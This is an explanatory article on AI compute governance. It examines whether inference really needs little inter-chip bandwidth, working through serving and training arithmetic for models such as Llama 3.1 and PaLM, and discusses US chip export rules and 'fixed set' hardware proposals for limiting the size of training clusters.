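# The assumption that AI inference needs little bandwidth between chips, in compute-verification proposals from 2022 to 2024

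## What did the early proposals assume about serving a model?

Researchers in compute verification, a field of AI governance, study how one party could check, from the computing hardware, whether another is following a rule about AI. Most of these rules concern training, the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In inference, or serving, the developer runs the trained model to answer requests without changing its weights. Many proposals from 2022 to 2024 assumed that training takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, while a trained model can run on a few chips with slow links. If this is true, a government could export chips that serve models well but train them badly, and an inspector could learn a good deal about a data centre from its cables.

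In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring the chips behind large training runs, Shavit (2023) wrote in a parenthesis that people could run a copied model on consumer graphics cards because inference "requires far lower inter-chip communication bandwidth". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagined groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else, "enough for inference tokens but not training gradients". (Tokens are the words and word-pieces that a language model takes in and puts out; gradients are the weight changes that training computes.) Shavit was describing the links between the chips that run a model, whereas Scher and Thiergart kept those links fast within each group and limited only the connection leaving it.

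### Why a verifier wants to tell training from serving

Shavit calls the two parties the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover develops or runs AI systems and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the Verifier checks whether it does. They may be a company and its government, or two governments with a treaty. Shavit treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", a party that will break a rule if it can still look compliant, so the Verifier can't rely on the Prover's word alone.

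A rule may restrict large training runs but not serving. One example goal in Scher and Thiergart is to confirm that a known set of chips is not carrying out a training run above an agreed amount of computation, since the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the resulting model's risk. They allow that later agreements may also have to cover inference. Shavit compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or, in a different configuration and over a longer time, bomb material, so inspectors have to establish which. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart both worked, points out in its *Summary* of their paper that most chips that run AI can also train it. Others must therefore be able to check a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference.

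The distinction between serving and training is still central to the field. For example, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) treated idling and serving as permitted and training as prohibited. Kimpson fitted a detector to the electric current of a chip that was idle or serving, then tested whether it raised an alarm on training.

A Prover will be reluctant to show anyone its code, weights or data. Unlike most other evidence, the capacity of its network cables reveals none of these.

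### Chips, memory and links

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an NVIDIA data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights and the intermediate results that the processor is working on. This memory has a capacity, measured in gigabytes, and a bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read it. Links carry data between accelerators, and the rate at which they do so is the inter-chip bandwidth discussed in the early proposals.

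Two main kinds of link connect chips. Scale-up links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, join the chips within one server or, in newer systems, one rack. A scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the servers or racks to each other. The table below gives NVIDIA's published figures for the H100, a leading chip when the early proposals appeared, and for Rubin, NVIDIA's current generation. The one exception is the H100's scale-out figure, which assumes the 400 gigabit-per-second connection that Scher and Thiergart treat as standard. Link rates are totals for both directions.

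| Per chip | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up links | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Scale-out network | about 0.1 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |

The H100's bandwidth is on the order of a few thousand gigabytes per second for memory, a thousand for scale-up links and a hundred for the scale-out network. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) also puts scale-up links an order of magnitude above the network that joins them. The two kinds of connection also differ in delay. Inside a scale-up system, every pair of chips has a direct path with the same delay, whereas traffic on a scale-out network passes through several switches and competes with other traffic, so its delay varies. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds that several accelerators may have to share one network port.

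Consumer graphics cards lack fast links between chips. Shavit uses this difference to distinguish "ML chips", which his scheme would monitor, from gaming cards such as the RTX 4090.

### One training step

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published so much about how it trained and served the model. Its 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 810 GB. That is ten times the memory of an H100 chip, so even one replica, meaning a complete working copy of the model, needs many chips.

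Training a copy of a model takes more memory than serving it, because the chips must also store the gradients and the running statistics used to turn gradients into weight changes. Xu and colleagues calculate that storing the weights alone takes at least 13 H100s, and storing the full training state takes at least 102. Meta used more than 16,000 to finish training sooner. By the same calculation, finishing the run in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s, while 102 would need some thirty years. Developers therefore run many replicas side by side on different text. In Meta's set-up, each training replica occupied 128 chips.

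Those 128 chips divide the work in two ways. The model has 126 layers, and every token passes through all of them in order. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips, and Meta split the layers into 16 stages. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of each layer among several chips, and Meta used the eight chips of one server for each stage.

A training step begins when each replica receives its own batch of text, a small amount of data. Between layers, the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers, called activations, which take up 32.8 KB. In each layer, the eight chips of a stage produce partial results and must combine them before the next operation can start. Xu and colleagues work through a case with 8,192 tokens at once, whose activations total 268 MB. Each chip must send about 470 MB to combine the partial results. To do this in one or two milliseconds,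 each chip needs 235 to 470 GB/s of outgoing bandwidth, which is roughly what the H100's NVLink can deliver and five to nine times what a 400-gigabit network port can. A pipeline cut needs less bandwidth because the same 268 MB crosses once to the next stage, whose layers then run without further traffic across the cut.

After the last layer, the training program compares the model's predictions with the real text, then works backwards through the layers, sending gradients for the activations across the same cuts in reverse. Each replica ends up with a gradient, or proposed change, for every weight. The replicas have processed different text, so their gradients differ, and the chips must average them before applying them. This exchange is called gradient synchronisation. At two bytes per gradient, each replica sends about 810 GB and receives about 810 GB. All replicas then apply the same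 averaged change and start the next step. In ordinary training this happens after every batch, for weeks or months.

### One served request

Suppose a user sends the finished model a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits can identify any token, and the prompt is about 2 KB. A dispatching program passes the prompt to one replica. Each of Meta's replicas used 16 H100s in two servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between the two.

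The replica first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill. The traffic inside the replica has the same form as in the forward half of a training step. The eight chips exchange data at every layer, and about 33 MB of activations cross the pipeline cut. Prefill also fills the KV cache, which stores attention keys and values for each token so the chips don't have to process the earlier text again at every later step. For this model the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or half a gigabyte for the prompt. As Meta (2025) explains, the chips' calculation speed limits prefill.

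In the next phase, decode, the replica generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the weights and the KV cache from memory, compute, and add an entry to the cache. Memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The messages between chips are now tiny (32.8 KB for one token) but numerous. Xu and colleagues assume two exchanges per layer, or 252 per token, and a target of 10 to 25 milliseconds per token. If communication may take up a tenth of that time, each exchange has 4 to 10 microseconds. At that timescale, a link's fixed delay matters more than its bandwidth.

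Each replica sends out its finished tokens at 17 bits apiece. Inference produces no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged, so the replicas have nothing to synchronise. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes the simplest way to serve more users as deploying identical copies of the model, each of which handles its requests independently.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its weights. A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model replaces part of each layer with many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, selects eight of 256 experts for each token. All the experts must still be in memory, so operators place them on different chips. This is a third way of dividing a model, called expert parallelism. In every such layer, each token's activations travel to the chips that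 hold its experts, and the results travel back. This traffic is uneven because the text determines which experts are used most. Both training and serving produce it.

### Three claims in one assumption

"Inference needs little bandwidth" can refer to the links inside a replica or to the connections between replicas, and it often comes with a further idea about how many chips a replica has. It is best to take these as separate claims:

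- **Claim 1:** a replica fits on a few chips.
- **Claim 2:** the chips of a replica need only weak links to each other.
- **Claim 3:** separate replicas hardly need to communicate.

Shavit's remark about consumer graphics cards depends on Claim 2, and also on Claim 1 if the person with the copied model owns only a handful of cards. Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips depend on Claim 3 and on each group being large enough to hold a replica. They do not depend on weak links being sufficient inside a replica, because the chips in a group keep their fast links.

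One claim can be true while another is false. For example, if a replica runs with tensor parallelism on the eight chips of a single server, Claim 1 holds because a few chips are enough. But weak links between those chips are not enough, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that tensor parallelism over eight GPUs runs 10 to 30 times slower with only PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a computer, than with NVLink.

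A replica can also be large and still need little bandwidth between its machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses networks such as Petals, which split a single request over scattered machines that need not trust one another. If such a network ran Llama 3.1 405B with two layers on each machine, the replica would span 63 machines. Each machine would hold about 13 GB, which fits on a good gaming card. Each link between machines would carry 32.8 KB per token, which a 100-megabit internet connection can send in under three milliseconds. The answer would come slowly, since every token has to pass through 63 machines in turn and each hop adds its own delay, but bandwidth would not be the obstacle.

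Traffic between replicas can be heavy even when each replica is a single chip. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, takes up 16 GB and fits easily on one H100, so a replica needs no links between chips. Suppose the operator dedicates one such chip to prefill and another to decode. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) explains that operators of large services have a reason to do this, because the two phases strain different parts of the hardware and separating them raises the overall use of the chips. The KV cache must then move from the prefill replica to the decode replica. For this model the cache is about 131 KB per token, so a 1,000-token prompt that arrived as 2 KB of text produces 131 MB of traffic between the replicas.

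Finally, an operator could spread one copy of a large sparse model over all 72 chips in a rack, connected by fast links, and have each rack serve its own users. Claims 1 and 2 would both be false for that system, but the racks would send each other almost no data.

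## Why did a few weakly linked chips seem enough in 2022 to 2024?

In 2022 and early 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion weights, was still a common reference point for large language models. Anyone could download two dense models of about the same size: Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights and came from a research project called BigScience. Several research groups showed that people without a data centre could run OPT or BLOOM on a single cheap card or over ordinary internet connections. These results made Claims 1 and 2 look reasonable. But Google engineers had already published figures for serving an even larger model quickly, using 64 chips with fast links between them.

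### How many chips hold the weights?

GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, had up to 80 GB of memory each, so at least five chips were needed to hold the weights. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the same minimum, though it lists the weights as 325 GB because it uses binary gigabytes. A server usually had eight of these chips, so it could hold a replica with memory left over.

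Some of the remaining memory has to hold the KV cache. GPT-3 has 96 layers and represents each token as 12,288 numbers. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* that a model of this shape needs 9.6 GB of cache for a text of 2,048 tokens. Five chips have 50 GB left after the weights, so they can work on about five such texts at once.

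Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s, so Meta ran each copy on two servers. But an operator can also fit the model on one server by storing its weights less precisely. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a version that does this by keeping most of the feed-forward weights at 8 bits. It processed prompts up to 50% faster than the two-server version. Early attempts occasionally produced corrupted answers despite good benchmark scores. After some corrections, Meta compared 100,000 responses from each version and found very little difference in quality.

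Lower precision also helped people with consumer cards. At 16 bits, BLOOM takes up 352 GB, which fills 44 cards with 8 GB each. At 8 bits it needs 22 cards, according to Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*. Chips have also gained memory since then. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) simulates Llama 3.1 405B on single servers with eight recent AMD chips. Three of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would hold the model's 16-bit weights. Claim 1 was therefore correct for the dense models of 2022 to 2024, and it is even easier to satisfy today.

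### One card and no links

Offloading lets a model run on fewer chips than would be needed to hold its weights. The weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, and the program copies them to the GPU one layer at a time. This is slow because every new token needs every layer. For OPT-175B, each pass through the model requires moving 350 GB over the PCIe connection, which takes 11 seconds at 31.5 GB/s, however fast the GPU is.

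FlexGen, the system that Shavit cites for his remark about consumer graphics cards, copies one layer to the GPU and applies it to a large group of requests before fetching the next, so the time spent copying is spread over many requests. It can also compress the weights and the KV cache to 4 bits, so that both fit in ordinary memory without the slow disk. With this compression, OPT-175B's accuracy at predicting the next word on a standard test fell only from 75.8% to 75.6%.

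Sheng and colleagues used FlexGen to run OPT-175B on one NVIDIA T4, a data-centre card with 16 GB of memory, in a machine with 208 GB of ordinary memory. Each request had a prompt of 512 tokens and an answer of 32. With 144 requests at once, FlexGen generated 1.12 tokens per second in total, about a hundred times as many as earlier offloading systems. But the batch took 4,072 seconds, so each user would have waited 68 minutes for 32 tokens, perhaps two sentences. A single request took 612 seconds, about 19 seconds per token.

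Sheng and colleagues intended FlexGen for jobs such as running benchmarks or extracting information from a company's documents, where, unlike with a chatbot, nobody is waiting for the next word. One card with no links to other cards was enough for such jobs.

### Why a pipeline cut tolerates a weak link

People who wanted faster answers could pool their cards through pipeline parallelism. For a model of GPT-3's width, only about 25 KB per token (12,288 numbers at two bytes each) crosses each cut between cards. In *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM, a widely used serving program, sends two sets of numbers of this size at each cut.

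A 100-megabit internet connection carries 25 KB in two milliseconds. Petals, whose volunteers each hold a few of a model's layers, relies on transfers this fast. In 2023 tests of Petals, Borzunov and colleagues split BLOOM, at 8 bits per weight, across three servers with one A100 each and throttled the network between them. As an upper bound, they also ran BLOOM on three A100s connected by NVLink inside one server.

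| Connection | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second, one request |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, one server | negligible | 2.46 |
| 1 Gbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| 100 Mbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 100 ms | 1.23 |

Reducing the bandwidth tenfold, from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s, reduced the speed by only 3%. The longer delay reduced it by 26%. It added about 210 milliseconds per token, close to the 200 milliseconds expected from four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds each (from the user to the first server, on to the second and the third, and back). In a more realistic test, with 14 small servers in Europe and North America, Petals still produced 0.83 tokens per second, which is slow for a chatbot but fast enough for a patient user to hold a conversation.

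Delay matters so much because the model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before. A training pass sends a whole text through the layers at once, so the number of messages depends only on the number of cuts. Generating a text of the same length takes that many messages for each token. Borzunov and colleagues remark that, against their intuition, inference was harder than fine-tuning in cheap set-ups. This is less damaging to the early proposals than it may sound, because the fine-tuning in Borzunov and colleagues' system trains only a small set of extra weights, which stay on the user's own machine, so the volunteers never have to exchange gradients for the full model.

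Bandwidth becomes important when many tokens are sent together. When the same three servers processed batches of 64 texts, the drop from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s reduced their speed by 28%. Long prompts have a similar effect because a 2,048-token prompt requires sending 50 MB across each cut.

Sheng and colleagues ran OPT-175B through Petals on 24 T4s with a good network and got 0.08 tokens per second for each card. One T4 running FlexGen, which uses offloading, got 0.69 without compression. They concluded that offloading makes better use of each card, but that a network like Petals is better when someone is waiting for the answer.

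A pipeline also leaves chips idle. In *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, Mirzaei and Mitra (2026) model the time for *W* units of work in a pipeline of *P* stages as *W* + *P* − 1 times the duration of one stage. One token in a five-stage pipeline therefore takes five stage-times, and each chip works for only one of them. If 16 requests each contribute a token, the group takes 20 stage-times and each chip works for 16. Meta likewise found that splitting a batch of requests into two smaller ones improved the throughput of its two-server replica, though it added some delay. An operator with enough requests can therefore keep a pipeline busy, but this doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

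### Splitting every layer takes far more traffic

With tensor parallelism, all the chips work on the same token at once, so each answer can arrive sooner. But the two exchanges in every layer add up. For one token of a GPT-3-sized model, the partial results amount to

2 exchanges × 96 layers × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB.

This is 192 times as much as crosses a pipeline cut. The chips send even more, because they must first add up the partial results and then share the totals. In the standard method, each of *t* chips sends 2(*t* − 1)/*t* times the size of the data, which is 1.75 times for eight chips. The formula from Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues also counts one exchange at the model's input, and gives about 8.3 MB per chip for each token. When they logged the traffic of smaller Llama models on H100s, the number and size of the messages matched their formulas.

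The next table applies these figures to a GPT-3-sized model. The times assume the link runs at full speed and ignore its fixed delay. The times for the A100's NVLink are based on 300 GB/s in each direction.

| | One pipeline cut | Tensor parallelism, each of 8 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent per token | 25 KB | 8.3 MB |
| Data sent for a 2,048-token prompt | 50 MB | 17 GB |
| Time for the prompt at 1 Gbit/s | 0.4 s | 136 s |
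| Time for the prompt at 100 Gbit/s | 4 ms | 1.4 s |
| Time for the prompt over NVLink | 0.2 ms | 57 ms |

During decode, a data-centre network could handle the traffic for a single request, since 100 Gbit/s carries 8.3 MB in under a millisecond. The bigger obstacle is that all 192 exchanges must happen one after another. Over Petals' slowest connection, each would take at least 50 milliseconds, so one token would take at least 9.6 seconds. This is why nobody runs tensor parallelism over the internet, and why the Petals results are little help in judging what links a fast service needs.

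The hardware on sale may have encouraged the assumption. *Flash Communication* (2024) describes a typical inference server in which eight NVIDIA L40 cards share data over PCIe at 64 GB/s and reach other servers over 100-gigabit Ethernet. NVLink provided 600 GB/s in the A100 servers that developers bought for large training runs. An observer could easily conclude from these products that fast links were for training.

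Yet measurements of the performance penalty were also available. *EnergonAI* (2022) tested tensor parallelism on a server where NVLink joined the GPUs only in pairs. Two GPUs worked well together, but with four, some traffic had to use the slower PCIe and performance fell sharply. Even over NVLink, communication between GPUs can take up 30 to 40% of decode time, according to Mirzaei and Mitra.

### Google's 64-chip replica

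The clearest contrary evidence appeared in November 2022. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes serving PaLM 540B, Google's largest dense model, on the company's TPU v4 chips. Each chip had 32 GiB of memory and 270 GB/s of bandwidth to its neighbours. The model's 540 billion weights would have fitted on 16 chips at 8 bits per weight, or on 32 at 16 bits, but Pope and colleagues used 64.

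Pope and colleagues used 64 chips mainly for speed, since more chips can read the weights from memory faster. At 8 bits per weight, each of 16 chips would hold about 34 GB, and reading it at 1,200 GB/s would take 28 milliseconds, before any time for communication. With 64 chips, the reading takes 7 milliseconds. They measured a total of 28.5 milliseconds per token while serving 64 requests at once. A user who sent a 64-token message in an ongoing conversation got a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds.

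Pope and colleagues report that this fast configuration had a utilisation of only 14%, meaning that 14% of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed went into running the model. With 512 requests at once and 16-bit weights, utilisation rose to 33%, but each token took 94 milliseconds. The fast configuration used about 2.4 times as many chip-seconds per token, which is their measure of cost. Prefill was more efficient, with utilisation of up to 76%.

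Adding chips speeds up inference only if communication between them doesn't cancel out the time saved. In the simplest way of splitting a layer, every chip must receive all the activations, so communication takes as long with 64 chips as with eight. Pope and colleagues instead divided each weight matrix along both its rows and its columns. Each chip then needs only part of the activations, and communication time halves when the number of chips quadruples. They also compared their results with NVIDIA's published figures for a model of similar size on A100s. NVIDIA's utilisation peaked at 46% with 16-way tensor parallelism but at only 33% with 32-way, which Pope and colleagues took as a sign of a communication bottleneck. Their own system reached 44% for the same model with a 64-way split, which they attributed partly to the larger number of chips connected by fast links in a TPU system.

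### The minimum and the economical number of chips

The minimum number of chips is the size of the weights, plus a little cache, divided by the memory of one chip. The economical number depends on how many requests the replica can serve together. In each decode step, the chips read the weights once and use them for every request in the batch, so a larger batch lowers the cost per token. But each request needs its own KV cache, and additional chips provide the memory for it.

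This effect can be strong for a model with GPT-3's dimensions. Five 80 GB chips have room for five texts of 2,048 tokens, as calculated above. Eight chips have 290 GB left after the weights, enough for 30 texts. If all the chips work in parallel and memory is the bottleneck, a step takes about the same time in both cases, because each chip reads its full 80 GB once. Eight chips then produce 30 tokens in the time that five chips produce five. This is almost four times as many per chip, although the extra exchanges between chips would reduce the gain.

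Published results from 2022 and 2023 differ even more. The table shows each set-up's best speed for one request and its best total.

| Set-up | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, all requests | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGen: OPT-175B on one T4 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Petals: BLOOM on ten RTX 3090s at 1 Gbit/s | 1.65 | 11.7 | 1.17 |
| BLOOM on eight A100s | 4.18 | 100.6 | 12.6 |
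| PaLM 540B on 64 TPU v4s | 35 | 5,460 | 85 |

The comparison is rough. A T4 is a much weaker chip than an A100 or a TPU v4, and FlexGen's figures, unlike Google's, include the time to read the prompts. But PaLM is three times the size of the other models, which should have made it slower.

A smaller model can be served efficiently on fewer chips. Pope and colleagues got 37% utilisation from PaLM 62B on only eight TPUs, slightly more than they got from the larger model on 64. A few chips could therefore be economical for a medium-sized model, but these eight had fast links between them.

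Someone with a stolen copy of GPT-3 could have waited minutes for an answer, so the minimum was the right number for that person to consider. A company with millions of users would have looked at the last two columns of the table. The early assumption was correct about what was possible with a few weakly linked chips, but it did not hold for fast or cheap service with the largest models, as Google's figures had shown four months before FlexGen appeared.

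## How did export rules and proposals for restricted chips use the assumption?

In October 2022, the US government began requiring a licence to export fast chips to China, but only if the chips could also exchange data with other chips above a set speed. The government dropped this speed test a year later because chips below the limit had turned out to be useful for training. In the document announcing the change, it also asked for ideas for a product in which a fixed group of chips would have fast links to each other and a slow connection to everything else.

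### The 600 GB/s threshold

The original definition of a restricted chip appears in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule restricted chips that met two conditions. First, the chip's trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second is exactly at this limit. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting all its connections and both directions. Traffic between the chip and its own memory did not count.

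NVIDIA's A100 only just met both conditions. NVIDIA then made the A800, and later the H800, for Chinese customers. These chips calculated as fast as the A100 and H100, but their NVLink bandwidth was cut to 400 GB/s. The definition also covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher rate, so NVIDIA could not have complied by using a software setting that the buyer could reverse. The table gives NVIDIA's specifications for these chips and two later ones. Processing performance is on the Bureau's scale.

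| Chip | Processing performance | NVLink | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The definition mentions neither training nor inference. The Bureau wanted to keep China from using supercomputers and AI for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance, and some of these uses mainly involve running a finished model, so it did not treat inference as harmless. But the two conditions still allowed the sale of chips that calculate fast and communicate less well, a combination that suits inference under the early assumption.

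But the H800's 400 GB/s link is still fast. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, each chip sends 470 MB in one exchange, which takes about 1 millisecond over the H100's NVLink, 2.4 over the H800's and 9.4 through a 400-gigabit network port. The H800's transfer time is much closer to the unrestricted chip's than to that of a chip with only a network connection.

The threshold was also oddly targeted, because a slower NVLink slows tensor parallelism in both training and serving. Gradient synchronisation, which only training needs, runs mostly over the scale-out network, and a buyer of H800s could still connect them with the fastest InfiniBand available. Because Claim 2 is false for fast service with large models, the rule hindered serving in much the same way as training. It hindered neither very much, since DeepSeek both trained its V3 model on H800s and serves it on them.

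### Why the Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth test

When it announced the revised rule in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. It cited public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of the first rule's effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is more specific: the Bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". (In one reply to a commenter, the same document has the Bureau retaining the transfer-rate parameter. The new definition contains no such parameter, so the reply seems to be a mistake.)

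The new definition is based only on arithmetic performance, so a data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more is now restricted however slow its links to other chips are. This covers the A800 and the H800. The Bureau also added a test of performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the rule with more, smaller chips. A chip with a performance as low as 1,600 falls into the most restricted class if its density is at least 5.92. A second, less restricted class begins at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

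This change is evidence about training rather than inference. The Bureau had found that a moderate cut in link speed did not prevent training, but it did not say how much bandwidth inference needs. Its reasons for the change again included the "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses.

Another American rule, Executive Order 14110, was issued that same month. It required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The computing threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Unlike the export rule of 2022, the order's bandwidth threshold applied to the network between servers, where gradient synchronisation takes place. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

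Once the export rules no longer counted link speed, NVIDIA restored NVLink to its full 900 GB/s in its next chip for China, the H20. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. With a processing performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, it narrowly missed both sets of criteria for the less restricted class. It is poor for training, which needs a lot of arithmetic, but very good for decode, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The export rule therefore led to something like a serving chip, but with fast links and slow arithmetic instead of the reverse.

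In April 2025 the government closed this gap as well, through a letter to NVIDIA. The company told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter made link speed a criterion in export policy again, alongside memory bandwidth, the kind of bandwidth that matters most for generating text.

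The United States then loosened its policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H20 as the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could previously buy legally. It describes the newly permitted H200 as about six times as powerful and well suited to both large-scale training and inference. Under the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule, officials review applications for such chips case by case if the chips stay below limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Eligibility for this review does not depend on the speed of links between chips. American export policy has therefore moved away from the idea that link speed can separate inference chips from training chips.

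### Fixed Set: fast links inside, slow links outside

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to prevent large numbers of restricted chips from working together on a large training run. It could then exempt chips with such a safeguard from the controls. As an example, it described a product with up to 256 accelerators that communicate freely with each other but exchange no more than 1 GB/s with the outside in at least one direction. The Bureau wanted owners to still be able to train models "at a small or medium scale", but it did not mention inference. It also asked what such products would cost, how long they would take to develop and whether anyone would buy them.

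The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, welcomed the request and argued that technical solutions could supplement export controls. At RAND, a policy research organisation, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) used the Bureau's question almost word for word as the subtitle of *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Fixed Set comes from this paper. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest later account in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

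In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect at high speed only to the others. Each chip stores a secret key in a protected circuit called a root of trust. In the Bureau's sketch, the chips use these keys to sign messages to each other, so that each can check whether a message came from its own pod. The pod has one slow connection to the outside. The chips also test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any.

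Limiting bandwidth in one direction is enough to slow training, because every replica must both send and receive data to synchronise gradients. At 1 GB/s, the 810 GB of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B would take 13.5 minutes to leave a pod at every training step. Sending finished answers from inference would use very little of the connection's bandwidth.

A fixed set leaves the links between its own chips at full speed and restricts the network outside it, whereas the 2022 threshold led NVIDIA to slow the links inside a server and leave the outside network untouched. O'Gara and colleagues expect limits on cluster size to leave smaller-scale training and inference possible. For inference, this depends on Claim 3 and on a pod large enough to hold a replica, as it does for Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips. A pod of 256 chips had plenty of room for a replica in 2023. Meta's Llama replica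 used 16 H100s, and Google's PaLM replica used 64 TPUs. In a pod of eight H100s, Llama would have fitted only at reduced precision. O'Gara and colleagues list the right pod size and the right external limit among their open questions.

### What makes a fixed set hard to enforce

A cooperative owner could report how the chips are connected, since the software that manages a cluster has this information. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that such software could stop an owner who wants to cheat. Enforcing the limit in the chips, network cards or switches is safer, but these parts can mostly detect only what is directly connected to them. A server's processor, for example, can identify the network cards attached to it but may have no information about the layout of the rest of the cluster.

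They suggest that the chips encrypt everything they send to each other, so that whoever controls the keys controls how many chips can take part. The H100 already has circuits to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but it would probably need similar ones for NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues think manufacturers may add them anyway, to protect customers' models from theft. If not, the chips could occasionally challenge each other to prove their identity, though this would be less secure.

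Encryption would also allow a more flexible design, which O'Gara and colleagues call an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners, but the manufacturer does not fix the members of a pod in advance. Only a regulator or another trusted body can raise the maximum. An operator serving models that outgrew the old limit could apply for a higher one, but an attacker could try to forge the instruction that raises it. Broken chips are a particular problem for the fixed set. Some chips in a large cluster are always failing, and it is an open question how an owner could replace one without also being able to add one.

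The chips in a pod can average their gradients over their own fast links first, so only one copy has to leave the pod. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore use a few compromised devices as a bridge between pods. If an attacker unlocked a single 400-gigabit port, the 810 GB in the Llama example would leave in 16 seconds instead of thirteen and a half minutes. Restrictions that an attacker must defeat on every chip, such as a licence that each chip needs to run, do not have this weakness.

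The owner might also send data through PCIe to the server's main processor and from there to other machines. This is slower than a direct link, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that designers could add further delay. They are more worried about training methods that need less communication. They think such methods would weaken limits on cluster size more than they would weaken licensing or checks on a chip's location.

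### Later versions of the fixed set

Scher and Thiergart adapt the same idea for treaties with their groups of 128 chips. They cite Kulp and colleagues for the earlier discussion of bandwidth limits, but they rely more on inspectors than on the chips. They think inspectors with physical access to a data centre could enforce a limit with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. This avoids having to build a tamper-proof chip, but a government would have to let foreign inspectors in.

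The idea returned to export policy in 2025, when the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggested allowing more exports of chips that have certified security features. Its examples include selling chips in fixed sets, restricting their bandwidth, checking their location and issuing licences that expire. The purpose is to prevent unauthorised training of models with military uses, so the same two conditions apply as for the original fixed set.

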